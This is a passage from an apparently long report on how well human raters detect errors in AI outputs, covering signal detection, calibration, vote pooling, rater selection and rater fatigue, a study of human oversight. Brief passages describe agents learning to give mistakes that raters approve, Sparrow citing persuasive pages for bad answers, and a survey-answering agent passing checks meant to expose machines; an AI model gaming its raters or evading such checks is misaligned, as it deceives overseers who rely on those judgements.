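where $p$ is the proportion of bad answers. For a $d'$ of 1.53 and a $p$ of 2 per cent, $c^{*}$ is about 2.5. A rater with that criterion would catch only about one bad answer in 26 and still score 98 per cent. So the best strategy for a high score is to approve of almost everything, which is one of several reasons why people miss rare failures. A warning changes the best criterion too. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) models a person who works with an automatic alarm, and gives that person one criterion for cases in which the alarm sounds and another for cases in which it stays silent, since the alarm makes a real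 problem more likely.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a framework for human oversight of AI in general. They argue that oversight in high-risk settings depends on people reliably detecting errors, and that researchers should ask separately what affects a person's sensitivity to errors and what affects her readiness to report them. They suggest that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both. They also extend the theory from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, which requires researchers to choose a standard of fairness first. For example, someone who judges hiring advice by whether it favours men and women equally often may seem insensitive if the gold labels use a different standard, even though she applies her own perfectly.

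Oversight also requires acting on the errors that people detect. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. In their account, detecting errors works only if the errors are detectable, people can spot them and the available interventions are effective. The testers who felt that something was off about GPT-4o in 2025 had evidently detected a problem, but OpenAI launched the update anyway, and measuring the testers' $d'$ would not have captured that decision.

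An experiment on AI systems shows that a criterion can move while detection stays the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one requirement, and the models always saw a customer review that revealed any violation. The researchers varied the account of how an assistant had arrived at the recommendation, from no account at all to a detailed claim that it had verified the very requirement it had violated. The models caught between 99.3 and 100 per cent of the errors whatever the account, so the claims did not make them gullible. But longer accounts led to more false alarms, and the most susceptible model's rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58 to 96 per cent.

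These models were easy to test for gullibility because the proof of each error was on the screen. Hit rates so close to 100 per cent also make $d'$ and $c$ hard to estimate, since $z(1)$ is infinite. Chen and colleagues applied the standard correction, which adds a small constant to the counts, but the plain hit and false-alarm rates are safer to interpret. They also checked why each model had rejected a bad recommendation. In 98 per cent of the catches, the model named the requirement that the restaurant had violated. People might react differently, since past studies have often found that explanations make people trust an AI system too much.

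Many ratings are comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers and picks the better one. Because she must pick one, her general readiness to call answers bad does not affect her choice. If one answer is good and the other bad, the theory predicts that she will choose correctly with probability $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$, the inverse of $z$, turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. A rater with a $d'$ of 1.53 should choose correctly about 86 per cent of the time, whether she is as suspicious as A or as lenient as B. The prediction fails if she also favours the left-hand or the longer answer. Another disadvantage of comparisons for supervision is that one answer wins even when both are bad.

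Researchers need a fair number of bad answers to estimate a hit rate. In the test with 20 bad answers among 1,000, rater B's 12 catches are compatible with a true hit rate from about 40 to 80 per cent. A test in which half the answers are bad gives a much better estimate for the same effort, and researchers can then work out what the rater's accuracy would be when bad answers are rare. This assumes that she keeps the same criterion in both settings, but she may well change it if she notices that nearly everything she reads is fine. *Can we trust the judge?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes applying the theory to the people who judge debates between AI systems, so that researchers could include a model of human error in the tests.

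### What confidence is good for

Raters can also report how sure they are. A rater is calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right, so that she is correct on 70 per cent of the judgements in which she claims 70 per cent confidence. The usual way to score this is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who used it to evaluate weather forecasts:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

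Here $f_i$ is the rater's stated probability that her judgement $i$ is correct, and $o_i$ is 1 if the judgement is correct and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A rater who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, however often she is right.

Three raters can each judge 100 answers, get 70 right and still have different Brier scores, where lower is better. The first always claims 95 per cent confidence and scores 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by always saying 50 per cent. The second always says 70 per cent, so she is perfectly calibrated, and she scores 0.21. The third says 90 per cent on half of her judgements, of which she gets 45 right, and 50 per cent on the other half, of which she gets 25 right. She is perfectly calibrated too, but she scores 0.17 because she is less confident on the judgements that are more likely to be wrong.

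This difference has practical value. Suppose researchers can have an expert, who is always right, redo half of a rater's judgements. If they send the expert the third rater's 50 least confident judgements, the expert will correct 25 mistakes and leave five, for a final accuracy of 95 per cent. The second rater gives them no basis for choosing which judgements to send, so the expert would redo a random half and correct about 15 of her 30 mistakes, for a final accuracy of about 85 per cent.

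AISI suggests two other ways to use raters' confidence when training an agent. Developers could give less weight to choices a rater was unsure about, or to all the choices of a poorly calibrated rater. The second would require testing every rater on questions with gold labels, and raters who are well calibrated on those questions may not be on harder ones. Raters can learn from feedback how sure to be about facts they could have looked up, and still not know how sure to be about an argument they only half understand. A persuasive wrong answer may even raise their confidence while lowering their accuracy.

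Developers cannot treat a rater's confidence as evidence that a judgement is right until they have compared it with the correct answers. Bowman's participants were overconfident on the exam questions even when their votes were pooled. Jain and colleagues asked their raters to choose between "not at all", "somewhat", "mostly" and "completely" confident, but did not use the replies in their analysis. To calculate a Brier score from such replies, developers would need to decide what probability each word stands for. They could still check whether raters are right more often when they say "completely" without taking that step.

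### Majority votes

Instead of finding better raters, developers can ask several people to judge the same answer and take the majority verdict. This works very well if the raters make mistakes independently. If each of five raters is right with probability $p$, the probability that at least three of them are right is

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{5-k}$$

Jain and colleagues recruited 475 people online to judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and allowed them to search the web. Individual judgements matched the gold labels 75.1 per cent of the time. With $p$ set to 0.751, the formula gives an accuracy of about 90 per cent for the majority verdict of five independent raters and about 84 per cent for three. The actual majority verdicts, based on an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right only 80.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than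 the formula gives for three independent raters.

One reason is that some sentences are harder to judge than others. Suppose that raters are right 95 per cent of the time about half the sentences and 55 per cent of the time about the other half. Individual accuracy is then 75 per cent, much as Jain found. A majority of five raters is almost always right about the easy sentences, as individual raters nearly always are, but it is right only 59 per cent of the time about the hard ones. Overall the majority is right about 80 per cent of the time, even though no rater has influenced another. This split nearly reproduces the observed result, though many other mixtures of easy and hard sentences would too.

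A later test by Jain and colleagues gives some direct evidence that difficulty varied. It used the 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was least sure. Raters working unaided were right 71.3 per cent of the time when the AI system had reached the correct verdict and about 61 per cent when it had not, so the sentences the AI system got wrong were apparently harder for people too. Adding an AI system's vote to a human majority would therefore bring in some of the same mistakes, but not all of them, which is why the researchers could get better results by combining people and AI systems.

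Majority voting lowers accuracy on questions that mislead most people. If 30 per cent of raters can see what is wrong with an answer, a majority vote of five will be right 16 per cent of the time, and adding raters lowers that further. With a very large crowd, majority accuracy approaches the share of questions on which more than half of the crowd would be right individually. Adding votes therefore will not help when an agent's answers exploit a weakness common to most people. Developers would do better to recruit raters who make different mistakes, even if those raters are no more accurate on average. They could also send questions they expect most people to get wrong to someone with the relevant expertise.

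If raters make independent mistakes, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each one by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the rater is right. Suppose one rater is right 90 per cent of the time and two others are right 60 per cent of the time. A simple majority of the three is right 79 per cent of the time, which is worse than the best rater alone. With the weights, the best rater's vote counts for 2.2 and each of the others for 0.4, so the best rater always outvotes the other two and the group is right 90 per cent of the time.

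Using stated confidence for $p$ is risky. A rater who claims to be 95 per cent sure gets a weight of 2.9 and outvotes seven people who each claim to be 60 per cent sure. If she is no more accurate than they are, the weighting has replaced a vote of eight people with the opinion of the most confident one. Developers can avoid this by adjusting each rater's stated confidence to match her accuracy on questions with gold labels, but they need enough of these questions to measure that accuracy.

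### Discussion

Bahrami and colleagues, in *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), studied what happens when people share their confidence by talking. Pairs of people watched two brief displays and each privately decided which one contained a slightly different target. If they disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer. When the two had similar eyesight for the task, the pair did better than its better member. When one was much worse, the pair did worse than the better member would have done alone. The researchers explained this with a model in which the partners communicate how sure they are, and the pair's sensitivity is

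$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

In the model, two people who each have a sensitivity of 1.5 reach 2.1 as a pair, but if one has 1.5 and the other 0.4, the pair reaches only 1.3. The pair beats its better member if the weaker one has at least about 41 per cent of the stronger one's sensitivity. The weaker partner hurts the pair's judgment because she is, on average, as confident as the partner who sees better. Raters discussing an agent's answer about tax law would presumably face the same problem, perhaps a worse one, because people who know little about tax law may not realize it.

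Talking can also destroy the independence that makes voting useful. Navajas and colleagues (2018) tested a way around this in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*. A live audience of 5,180 people estimated numbers such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then, for some of the questions, in groups of five that discussed and agreed on an answer. The average of the groups' answers was considerably more accurate than the average of the initial answers, and the average of four groups, or 20 people, beat that of the thousands who had answered alone. Because the groups did not talk to each other, one group's mistakes could still cancel out another's.

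AISI cites both experiments as reasons to try pooled confidence and discussion in training AI systems. The gains may not carry over, so they need testing there. When people estimate a height, some guess too high and others too low, so their errors can cancel. If an answer fools most raters, their wrong verdicts don't cancel. Nobody was trying to mislead the audience either, whereas an agent that has learned what raters approve of may give every group the same tempting mistake. Discussion also takes five people's time for each judgement, which developers could have used to judge five separate answers.

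### Feeling careful, acting carefully and catching the error

All these measures start from a rater's final judgement. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, also recorded what people did before reaching a judgement. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described approving outputs without much thought and often realising this only afterwards. One said she came back to her senses when an AI system cited an article that did not exist. The researchers then brought 36 people with at least basic Python skills into a laboratory to supervise an AI coding agent. Smart glasses recorded where they looked, a watch took physiological measurements, and the computer logged every keystroke, test and message to the agent.

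Each participant completed six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round the agent produced one correct program, one with a visible defect and one with a silent defect. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could submit a program only after it passed automatic checks, which the researchers told them covered basic functions and did not guarantee that the program met every requirement. A visible defect made the checks fail, with a comment that exposed the problem, while a program with a silent defect passed. In a billing task, for example, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total, but the faulty version ignored them.

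Participants found the visible defects, since they could not continue until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. The rate varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 participants fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed a program that wrongly merged back-to-back gym classes into a single booking.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three meanings of good oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident people are in the result and how thoroughly they think they have checked it. Behavioural oversight is what they can be seen to do, such as reading the code or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. The results show how much the three can differ.

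Participants' confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether they had fixed a silent defect. When they had failed to fix one, they still rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Participants were shown between rounds how their programs had done, but their confidence did not become any better calibrated. Average confidence by task ranged only from 3.83 to 4.50, while the success rate ranged from 8 to 75 per cent.

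Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People who generally gave themselves high ratings were no more thorough than people who gave themselves low ones. If developers ask raters how carefully they checked an answer, they should therefore compare each rater's reply with her usual reply rather than rank raters against each other.

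Participants' actions were not a reliable guide either. In 65 of the 71 cases, they checked the program beyond what was compulsory. Most of the difference lay in what they looked for and whether they understood what they saw.

| Silent defects for which participants… | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| checked the program further | 33 | 32 |
| checked something relevant to the task | 18 | 22 |
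| produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 |
| recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Many checks were generic. Participants reran the example they had been given, or told the agent to check its own work. Testing the billing program with a cancelled charge seemed sensible but could not expose the defect, while testing it with a charge and an equal refund exposed it immediately, because the total should have been zero. In five cases, people produced output that showed the defect but did not realise what it meant. Counting the tests a supervisor runs would not capture these differences. Time was somewhat more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. They also spent a greater share of their time not typing when they recognised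 the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements gave no reliable signal.

Seeing the agent fail may have made people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with a correct program came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, showing raters an obvious error at the start of a session would not keep them vigilant.

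The success rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Participants checked no more often, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results more often. One participant, after learning that he had failed a task he thought he had done well, said that he suspected "a trap in the questions" and looked harder. In signal detection terms, people may have become better at telling faulty programs from correct ones, or they may only have become more suspicious. Data on how often people "fixed" correct programs could distinguish the two, but the published results cover only the defects.

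The tasks were also short, and some participants said that the low stakes gave them little reason to try hard. Someone supervising an agent at work might take more care, or might be rushed because they have many programs to approve. The programmers in these tasks could also run the program and see what happened. People rating a dialogue agent's answer about a medieval treaty or a persistent cough can't test it that way, so they may find it even harder to find evidence of their mistakes.

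## Selecting raters and setting their task

Once researchers can measure how well people judge, they can hire raters based on their results and compare different ways of asking them the same question.

### Lay people, experts and superjudges

Lay people recruited online are the cheapest raters, and on simple tasks several of them can replace an expert. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) traces the spread of crowdsourcing partly to a 2008 study in which the pooled judgements of non-experts matched expert quality on several language-labelling tasks.

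*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a study in which 165 people in the United States each labeled 20 texts, using tasks from 14 papers. These crowd workers agreed with human coders less than language models did, whether or not the coders mostly agreed with each other. The coders could also be wrong, so the result concerns agreement rather than accuracy. It still suggests that untrained crowd workers may add little to the supervision of a model that already applies the instructions more consistently than they do.

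Experts know more, but they are scarce, and knowing a subject is different from judging an argument about it. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell cite evidence that expertise reduces bias, but also that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. They propose looking for people of any profession who are unusually good at judging, whom they call "superjudges". They model the idea on Tetlock's superforecasters, whose skill came from particular methods and habits of thought and improved with practice and teamwork. Ordinary forecasters who received brief training in probability still benefited from it a year or two later.

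Irving and Askell suggest several ways to identify good judges, such as comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time, or experts. Each could introduce its own bias. If developers keep only the judges who agree with the majority, for example, they will dismiss the few who can see what is wrong with an answer that fools everyone else.

Nobody appears to have run tournaments like Tetlock's forecasting tournaments for people who judge AI systems, and smaller studies since 2019 have had mixed results on whether people improve. Bowman's participants barely improved over 100 questions with feedback, while Dissanayake's programmers fixed nearly twice as many silent defects in their second round as in their first. Neither experiment followed people for long enough to show whether the top performers kept their lead.

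A short test will not identify them. Suppose that raters' true accuracy averages 75 per cent and varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 points. On a 50-question test, luck alone adds a standard deviation of about 6 points, so only 40 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences. A rater who scores 90 per cent should then be expected to have a true accuracy of about 81 per cent:

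$$75 + 0.4 \times (90 - 75) = 81$$

With 200 questions the estimate rises to 86 per cent. It therefore mattered that the superforecasters did not fall back towards the average in later years, as people who had merely been lucky would have.

### Raters who use chatbots

Some of the highest-scoring raters may not be making the judgments themselves. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports keystroke records from 928 people in three studies on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, between May and July 2025. The researchers flagged anyone who pasted text or typed far fewer characters than their response contained, then checked each case by hand. About 9 per cent had submitted responses consistent with help from an AI system or another person, despite measures to deter it. These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard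 deviations.

A developer who searches for superjudges by their scores would therefore select many chatbot users. Suppose 9 per cent of candidates use a chatbot and score 1.5 standard deviations higher on average than the others. If the developer keeps everyone who scores above the chatbot users' average, half of the chatbot users pass and only about 7 per cent of the others do. More than two in five of those selected would be chatbot users.

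Other estimates vary widely, partly because platforms differ and researchers count different things. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text responses through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed workers using language models. This figure counts researchers, so it is weak evidence of how many workers use them. Researchers with more than five years' experience noticed more often (60 per cent), which suggests that others were missing cases. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI for parts of the survey.

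*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) describes an AI agent, built by Westwood, that can answer surveys without a person. The agent passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of data-quality checks, including logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and others overstate the danger and conflate different risks. One member of Rothschild's group works for Prolific and another used to advise it, as they disclose. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, whose researchers also included Prolific employees, that found little sign of such agents so far. Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher, called that analysis rigorous but said that coordinated fraud by people is a broader problem.

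All this evidence concerns surveys and written responses, and most of the detection methods depend on text. Researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues most often noticed an AI-like writing style or an unusually fast response, and those who took precautions mostly used warnings and attention checks. A rating is usually a single click, so a rater can show an answer to a chatbot on her phone and click the option it chooses, leaving no pasted text. Developers could ask raters to type a short reason and record the keystrokes, or include questions that chatbots are known to get wrong and careful people get right. Both methods would catch some cases, but the questions would need replacing whenever chatbots improve.

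Whether raters' use of chatbots does harm depends on why the developer wanted human raters. A chatbot may help if raters only need to look up facts. But if they are meant to check a dialogue agent independently, raters who consult a related model will tend to approve the errors that the two models share. If participants use chatbots in an experiment on people's accuracy, the results will also reflect the chatbots' accuracy.

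The person who passed the test may not be the one who does the rating. Companies that recruit people to train AI systems often pay according to local wages, so an account registered in Europe earns far more than one registered in a poor country. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which people sell such accounts after the identity checks are done. When qualified raters sell their accounts, the developer loses the benefit of having selected them carefully.

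### One general question or many specific ones

DeepMind used its Sparrow project to compare two ways of asking about harm. People held 1,078 conversations with the model that Sparrow started from, which was sometimes given a prompt that made it easier to provoke. In 538 conversations they tried to make it break one specific rule, and in the rest they tried to make it break a general rule against harmful statements, which listed the specific rules as examples. Other raters then judged every conversation against every rule, with two raters for each rule.

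When raters applied the general rule, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.37. For the specific rules, Glaese and colleagues merged the verdicts into a single judgement of whether the agent had broken any of them, and agreement rose to 0.53. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 0.29 to 0.46 and 0.47 to 0.59, come close but do not overlap. Agreement probably rose because specific rules leave less to interpretation. Two people can more easily differ about what counts as harm than about whether the agent gave financial advice. Even 0.53 is well below the 0.8 that researchers usually want.

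Specific rules also directed people to problems they would otherwise have missed. People aiming for any harm rarely tried to get financial advice from the agent, even though their list included the rule against it. But a developer who dropped the general question would have missed harms that no specific rule mentioned. At least 19 of the conversations aimed at general harm revealed such harms, all involving misinformation or hazardous information.

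The same paper reports that a classifier trained to spot rule-breaking did better when it received the specific rule along with the conversation. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that only predicted whether the conversation was unsafe. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen bad conversation higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With half the training data, the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.69.

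This result shows that a model learns more from specific labels if it is given the rule each label refers to. It does not show that specific questions produce better human judgements, because both classifiers learned from the same answers to specific questions, and the comparison did not use the only human answers to the general question. The two classifiers also differed in design, which may explain some of the gap.

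Checking specific rules takes more of raters' attention than answering one general question. DeepMind had 23 rules and limited raters to five at a time, so having two raters check every rule takes ten readings of each conversation, compared with two for a general question. Glaese and colleagues ran this complete check only for the comparison, not as their usual procedure.

An experiment could find the best number of rules if it gave every method the same amount of rater time. Researchers would need conversations with planted violations, some of which no rule on the list covers, and would randomly assign raters to one general question, five rules at a time, or the full list. Suppose that raters with five rules take three minutes and catch 70 per cent of the violations of those rules, while raters with all 23 take five minutes and catch only 40 per cent. The second method looks much worse.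 But covering every rule takes the first method five readings, or 15 minutes, and in that time three people could each read the conversation with the full list. If they miss violations independently, at least one of them will catch

$$1 - 0.6^3 \approx 78\%$$

The full list would then be better, unless the three tended to miss the same violations, as Jain's results on majority votes suggest they might, or their extra false alarms caused too many problems. The experiment should therefore also measure false alarms on good conversations and keep everyone working for a normal shift, because a list of 23 rules may be manageable in the first hour but not by the sixth.

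How developers divide the rules among raters also matters. Many of the people who chose between Sparrow's answers had never done the rule-checking task, so they may have unknowingly rewarded answers that broke the rules. Glaese and colleagues suggest this as one reason training did not reduce violations of five rules, including those on stereotypes and medical advice. Other possible reasons are that they collected less data on all five rules to protect raters' well-being and that Sparrow often found persuasive web pages to support bad answers. The first explanation fits their finding that the agent, when trained on preferences alone, gave answers people liked much more and broke the rules more often. Giving the rules to a random half of the preference raters would show how much of this comes from raters not knowing the rules and how much from their liking answers that break them.

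### Comparisons, scales and order

Developers can ask a rater to choose the best of several answers or to grade each one. Developers who compare grades from different raters assume that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Suppose that one rater gives answers A and B six and five points out of seven, and a stricter rater gives them four and three. Both prefer A. But if the generous rater sees only B and the strict rater sees only A, B receives five points and A receives four, and the developer concludes that B is better. Asking for a choice removes this problem, and a rater who picks the best of four answers provides three comparisons in one judgement.

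In a comparison, one answer wins even when all of them are bad, so Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind let raters mark a whole set of answers as poor. The reward model then learned to give such answers negative scores. To judge whether the agent had broken a rule, raters used a graded scale with an "unsure" option. Before analysis, the researchers discarded the unsure ratings and reduced the rest to "break" or "follow". This made the results easier to compare but lost the borderline cases, where raters most need help.

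Raters may also choose by a feature unrelated to quality. Sparrow could answer with or without a quotation from the web, and the researchers worried that raters comparing two answers would favour the one with evidence, or the one without, and not read carefully. They therefore tested each version of the agent against two rivals, one that always searched and one that never did. Whichever format the agent used, one rival used it too, so a rater with a favourite format still had to choose between two answers.

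The design reduces the problem but does not remove it. A rater who always picks an answer with evidence, and picks at random when two answers have it, will choose Sparrow half the time when it shows evidence and never when it doesn't. If Sparrow's answers were only as good as its rivals', it should win a third of the time, so showing evidence would raise its win rate even if its answers were no better.

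Position bias is easier to deal with. If raters pick the left-hand of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, a developer who always shows the new agent on the left will think it has improved. Under the scoring formula from the first section, an answer that unbiased raters would choose 73 per cent of the time wins about 80 per cent of the time on the left and 64 per cent on the right. Random placement brings the average to 72 per cent, almost removing the effect of the bias. It does not correct a preference for long answers, because an answer is the same length on either side.

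The order of the questions can also change a judgement. Before seeing any replies, raters of DeepMind's Sparrow said whether a reply should cite the internet. In about 7 per cent of cases they said yes and Sparrow cited nothing. After reading Sparrow's reply, they decided in 51 per cent of those cases that evidence would not have helped after all. Perhaps the reply made them notice something they had overlooked, such as that Sparrow was right to decline a medical question. Perhaps a fluent reply made evidence seem unnecessary. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by showing raters replies that look just as good but do need a source, and checking whether they change their minds about those too.

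### Time pressure and strain

Even a capable rater with a clear question may judge badly if she has to hurry. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post, quotes the Guardian's interviews with people who rate the answers of Google's Gemini models for the contractor GlobalLogic. One said that her time for each task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15, and that she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words in that time, sometimes more. Fifteen minutes is enough to read 500 words but not to check a difficult claim. The clinicians who worked on *FindTheFlaws* typically spent about twice as long on a single exam question.

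Under such limits, people have to decide what to skip. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for borderline grades and cases where the AI was likely to be wrong. Some concentrated on answers that were easy and pleasant to grade, which may keep a person motivated but is a poor way to find errors. The workshops studied participants' experience and did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

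Raters may also become distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that strain could change which answers people prefer. Their hypothesis is that raters who spend weeks on upsetting material, under pressure and with little support, will increasingly favour replies that validate a distressed user immediately and without conditions over replies that move on to advice. If a share $f$ of the ratings come from people in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the comforting reply by $\delta$, the overall probability becomes

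$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is what it would be without strain. If a fifth of the ratings are affected and strain adds 15 percentage points, a reply that would have won half its comparisons wins 53 per cent. Hiring more raters under the same conditions leaves the figure at 53 per cent, because their preferences have shifted in the same direction. Shared conditions can also make raters alike in other ways. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their ratings are only as informative as those of 48 independent people.

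Even a small shift, from 50 to 53 per cent, gives the comforting reply an advantage of about 0.12 in the reward model's score, and training can enlarge it. In an idealised model, training multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original language model. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their figures for $f$, $\delta$ and the correlation as illustrations, not measurements, and point out that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, who may not be the same people who compare a dialogue agent's answers.

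Their proposed audit would not settle the matter either. They plan to give 200 prompts, some from users in distress and some neutral, to three versions of the open model Tulu 3 from successive stages of its training, and measure features such as how early in a reply the model validates the user's feelings. A difference between versions would show that later training changed how the model treats distressed users, but not why. GPT-4o supplied some of the preference ratings in that training, so tired or upset human raters may have had little to do with the change.

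Testing the prediction that raters prefer more validation the longer they have worked with upsetting content requires records that only the companies have. Researchers could run a smaller experiment without those records, randomly assigning raters to an hour of distressing or neutral conversations and then asking everyone to make the same comparisons. An hour cannot reproduce months of strain, and deliberately upsetting people needs ethical review, but a clear difference would be the first direct evidence for the hypothesis. DeepMind's raters were allowed to skip distressing tasks or rules without penalty. This protects people and might also reduce the bias, but it means fewer ratings of the most harmful answers.

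### Rare failures

People get worse over time at spotting something that seldom happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the occasional jumps that were twice as long as usual. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, does not depend on how long they have been working. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group traced most of the difference to the criterion, since people who rarely find anything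 become more willing to say that nothing is there.

Neither effect seems to have been tested directly on people who rate dialogue agents' answers. Dissanayake's study comes closest, because participants fixed a silent defect more often straight after a visible one than when a correct program came in between. But two-thirds of those programs had defects, so failures were not rare. The effects may also work differently in raters. A person searching a picture can miss a tool by never looking at it, whereas a rater normally reads the whole answer. After fifty sound answers, though, she may stop opening the sources, which would produce the same pattern for a different reason.

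The experiment is simple but time-consuming. Researchers would show raters the same bad answers under two conditions, one where half of all answers are bad and one where 2 per cent are, and compare the hit rates. To include 20 bad answers, the first condition needs 40 answers and the second needs 1,000. At 15 minutes an answer, the first would take 10 hours and the second 250.

If the effect does appear, developers could mix known bad answers into the work so raters see failures more often. Wolfe's group kept people's criteria from drifting by giving them short bursts of searches with common targets and immediate feedback. But the bad answers would have to come often if raters' alertness fades as quickly as it seemed to in Dissanayake's small sample. Each one takes time raters could have spent on real answers, and raters may learn to recognise only the planted answers unless these resemble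 the agent's own mistakes.

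## How raters' beliefs and preferences affect their ratings

Even an alert rater with plenty of time may already have a view on the topic, expect the agent to be right, or prefer a certain style of writing. Any of these can change how she rates an answer, regardless of its quality.

### Why strong beliefs survive contrary evidence

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes two goals people can have when they reason. An accuracy goal is to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is, and a directional goal is to reach a particular conclusion. People with a directional goal can't simply believe what they like, because they also want reasons that would persuade a neutral observer. But they search their memory mainly for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, don't notice that the search is one-sided, and so feel objective.

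In one experiment that Kunda reviews, people read an article saying either that caffeine promoted a disease or that it protected against it. The first version was unwelcome to people who consumed a lot of caffeine, and the second to people who consumed little. Readers who got an unwelcome version were less persuaded than the others, listed fewer strengths in the research, and rated its methods as less sound, though they could still tell its stronger parts from its weaker ones.

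Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, shows that people who don't care whether a belief is true can hold on to it as stubbornly as people who want it to be true. Evidence bears on a belief only through other assumptions, such as that a source is reliable. When the evidence contradicts the belief, probability theory implies that people should lower their confidence more in whichever they were less sure of beforehand, the belief or the other assumptions. For example, when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, two astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Others then found Neptune. Le Verrier, one of the two, later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, and he believed until his death in a planet that does not exist.

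Suppose that a rater believes heat pumps cannot heat a house through a cold winter, and that an agent's answer cites a report that they do. Let $h$ be her belief, $a$ the assumption that the report is reliable, and $d$ the contrary citation. If the citation rules out only the combination of $h$ and $a$, and fits every other combination equally well, her belief afterwards should be

$$P(h\mid d) = \frac{1 - P(a\mid h)}{1 - P(a\mid h)\,P(h)}\;P(h)$$

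Gershman takes this formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens. The table gives its results for four raters. It also gives their trust in the report, calculated with the same rule and assuming that this trust did not depend on their belief at the start.

| Belief before | Trust in the report before | Belief after | Trust in the report after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 82% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 47% | 47% |
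| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 9% | 82% |

The rater in the top row loses nearly all her trust in the report but barely changes her belief. Given her initial belief and trust, she reasoned correctly.

Under this formula, a citation that contradicts a belief always weakens it a little, but people sometimes become more confident in the belief instead. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Both groups came away with stronger views. Many psychologists took this as proof of irrationality, but according to Gershman, later researchers reproduced the result with a rational model in which readers suspect scientists of bias. In that model, a study that contradicts readers' belief makes them more suspicious of scientists, which strengthens the belief.

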